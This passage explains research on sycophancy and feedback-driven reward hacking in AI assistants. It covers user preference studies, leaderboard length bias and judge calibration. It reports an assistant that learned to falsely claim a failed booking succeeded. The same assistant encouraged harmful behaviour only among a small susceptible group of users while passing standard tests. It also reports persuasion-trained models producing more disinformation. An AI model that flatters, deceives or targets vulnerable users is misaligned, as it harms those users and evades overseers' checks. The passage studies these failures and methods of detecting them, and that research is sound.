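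In a final study, 500 people tried all three assistants without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

Not every study finds that more flattery earns more approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model: one told to put accuracy before agreement, one told to flatter mildly, one told to flatter strongly, and one given no special instructions. When the researchers repeatedly challenged the models' answers to factual questions, accuracy was 81.9% for the version told to prioritize accuracy, 59.6% for the one with no special instructions, and 8.7% for the strongly flattering one.

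About 400 people then each used one of the versions to discuss policy or improve an email. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others, but did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so Naveed and Fain could have missed a modest difference.

The ordinary version already sided with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, so users may penalise candour more than they reward extra flattery. Training on ratings would still push a candid model towards agreement, though perhaps not as far as the strongly flattering version.

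Ordinary models are probably so agreeable in part because of their training. Fortune (2026) reports that 2024 research by Anthropic found that sycophancy is common among AI assistants and probably comes in part from human raters who prefer it.

### Models that learn whom to mislead

The experiments on ratings used fixed assistants, but *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied an assistant that kept learning from feedback. The researchers used language models to simulate users, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after short conversations. They trained the assistant on this feedback, collected feedback on the new version, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

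In one task, the assistant had to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error but couldn't see whether the booking had gone through, so the assistant learned to claim that it had. In another task, users talked about harmful desires, such as taking drugs, and gave positive feedback when the assistant encouraged them.

The researchers then made only some users in these therapy-like conversations susceptible, and gave the assistant background information about each user's character. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating nearly everyone else appropriately.

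This strategy can raise average ratings even when the group is tiny. Suppose susceptible users approve of a harmful answer 90% of the time and a responsible one 40% of the time, while other users approve of the harmful answer 10% of the time and the responsible one 80% of the time.

| Strategy | Average approval |
|---|---:|
| Responsible answers for everyone | 79.2% |
| Harmful answers for everyone | 11.6% |
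| Harmful answers for susceptible users only | 80.2% |

The targeted strategy is best by one percentage point, so an A/B test on approval would show a slight improvement. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to distinguish the assistant trained with 2% susceptible users from the original model. Adding ordinary safety data to the training did not help much, even when it made up three quarters of the total. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, filtering stopped the lies but led the assistant to discourage people from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

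The study used only simulated users, whose reactions depended on the researchers' instructions. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of their tasks was unrealistic. Their results show that a model can learn to identify and exploit a small group of susceptible users if one exists, but they don't show how large that group is among real users.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience instead of a single user. The models wrote sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a simulated audience of 20 people compared two messages, and the model trained on the one the majority preferred. In the version shown below, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for misrepresentation or disinformation.

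| Task | Model | Wins against the untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

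Dishonesty rose in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The largest increase, which the paper reports as 188.6%, was from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. Some of the other increases are too small to mean much. For example, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13, assuming each model wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products.

Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate, so winning an audience doesn't always require dishonesty. The result depends on what the audience rewards and what it can check. Real people judged only the product descriptions, not the election statements or posts. They chose the trained Llama's descriptions over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, which supports that part of the simulation.

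### Length and formatting

Raters also tend to prefer longer answers and answers with headings, lists and bold type. More informative answers tend to be longer, so content confounds the relationship a reward model learns between length and preference.

Suppose that in every recorded comparison, the preferred answer is correct and 100 words longer, while the rejected one is wrong. One reward model gives 2 points for being correct and nothing for length. Another gives 0.02 points per word and nothing for being correct. Both score the preferred answer 2 points higher in every pair, so they fit the data equally well. An assistant trained on the second model would learn to pad its answers.

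Leaderboards that rank assistants by raters' choices have a similar problem. Suppose assistant A writes the longer answer in 80% of its comparisons with assistant B.

| | Share of comparisons | Raters who prefer A |
|---|---:|---:|
| A's answer is longer | 80% | 60% |
| A's answer is shorter | 20% | 35% |

A wins 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 35% = 55% of all comparisons. If each assistant had written the longer answer half the time and the rates in the table had stayed the same, A would have won 47.5%.

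In 2024 the benchmark AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to compare each assistant's answers with those of a standard one, added an adjustment of this kind. It fits a regression to the judge's choices:

log-odds of winning = assistant's strength + effect of length difference + effect of the question's difficulty

It then sets the length difference to zero and calculates the win rate the regression predicts. To test this, the benchmark's developers told a single model to be brief or wordy. Its raw win rate varied from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjusted ranking also had a higher correlation with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous assistants (0.98 instead of 0.94). That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Arena's voters may also favour long answers.

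Chatbot Arena introduced "style control" in August 2024. Its regression includes differences in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Length had by far the largest effect. With the adjustment, some small models with long, heavily formatted answers fell in the ranking.

Whether such an adjustment is right depends on the question. If the website had given A a higher word limit, length would be a confounder, and removing its effect would make the comparison fairer. But assistants normally determine how much they write, so length is a mediator:

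- assistant → length → rater's choice
- assistant → content → rater's choice

The raw ranking estimates which assistant people prefer, while the length-controlled ranking estimates which they would prefer if both wrote equally long answers. Controlling for length removes an undeserved advantage if A's extra words are padding, but a real one if they are a worked example that helps people understand, and the figures in the table would be the same in both cases.

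The regression can also misestimate the effect of length. If an assistant writes more when it knows more about a subject, the regression attributes part of the benefit of knowledge to length. The adjustment also covers only the features included in the regression. Neither leaderboard's original list includes flattery, so a sycophantic assistant would keep the advantage it gains from flattery.

### Reward models trained on altered answers

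Developers can separate length from content by altering answers deliberately. They take a correct answer and introduce a factual error while keeping the length and tone the same, then train the reward model to prefer the original. They also make pairs that differ only in style and label them as ties. For a tie, training minimises

−½ log P(A preferred to B) − ½ log P(B preferred to A)

The loss on a tied pair is smallest when the two scores are equal, at 0.69, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. In the example of the two reward models, a tied pair whose answers differ in length would count against the model that rewards word count, and a pair in which one answer has an added error would count in favour of the model that rewards correctness.

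Crome, a method published in 2025, trains a reward model to judge answers by the qualities that should matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance. A language model lists these qualities and rewrites answers to improve or worsen one at a time. The reward model learns from pairs of original and rewritten answers, while other pairs teach it to ignore the remaining differences. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, Crome raised average accuracy by up to 5.4% over standard reward models. It also did better at choosing the best of many answers to safety and mathematics questions, where selecting from more answers usually exposes a reward model's errors.

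Both the list of qualities and the altered answers come from a language model. If that model leaves out something users need, the reward model may learn to ignore it. RewardBench can't show whether people would be better off with an assistant trained this way, because it tests whether the reward model agrees with existing labels.

It is also hard to change only one thing about an answer. A language model that lengthens an answer may also improve its grammar. If a reward model gives 0.2 points for the extra length and 0.5 for the better grammar, the score rises by 0.7, though only 0.2 of that is due to length. RATE, a 2024 method for measuring what reward models respond to, deals with this problem by rewriting twice.

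- The original short answer scores 3.0.
- The lengthened version scores 3.7, because it is also tidier.
- A second rewrite makes it short again, but it stays tidy and scores 3.5.

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that length adds 0.7 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct figure of 0.2. This works only if the side effects are the same in both rewrites. If shortening an answer also removes a useful fact, the difference still reflects content as well as length.

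Causal methods can't determine which qualities of an answer should count. Someone has to decide that praise for a bad business plan is irrelevant or harmful before using a pair of answers to train a reward model to ignore or penalise it.

### Calibrating a cheap judge

Developers often use a language model as a judge because it can score thousands of answers cheaply. To check its scores, they can collect trusted labels, such as an expert's verdict on each answer, for a small random sample. They then fit a curve that predicts the trusted label from the judge's score, and average the predictions over all the answers.

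Suppose experts check a sample of the current assistant's answers and approve of 80% of those the judge scores highly and 40% of the rest. Half of this assistant's answers get high scores, so its estimated approval rate is 60%. A new, more flattering assistant gets high scores for 70% of its answers. Using the same two approval rates, its estimate is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68%.

But if the flattery misleads the judge, experts might approve of only 60% of the new assistant's high-scoring answers. Its true approval rate would be 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%, lower than the current assistant's. This is the surrogate paradox again, with the judge's score as the surrogate. More scores from the same judge wouldn't reveal the error. A hundred expert labels for the new assistant probably would, since the average shortfall of 14 points is nearly three times its standard error. Subtracting that shortfall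 from the estimate corrects it, as in the doubly robust formula.

Eddie Landesberg's Causal Judge Evaluation (2025) combines calibration with error margins that account for the small number of trusted labels. He tested it on about 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with five versions of an assistant. On the full sample, with trusted labels for 5% of it, the method ranked 99% of the pairs of versions correctly. The trusted labels came from a stronger language model, so the test shows that a cheaper model can stand in for that one, but not that either model agrees with people.

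The choice of trusted label matters more than the calibration method. If the labels are ratings that users give at the end of a conversation, and users prefer flattery, even a perfectly calibrated judge will give flattering answers higher scores. A company could instead ask users weeks later whether they were glad they followed the advice, or have experts check the advice. These labels are expensive, but calibration may need only a few hundred for each new version.
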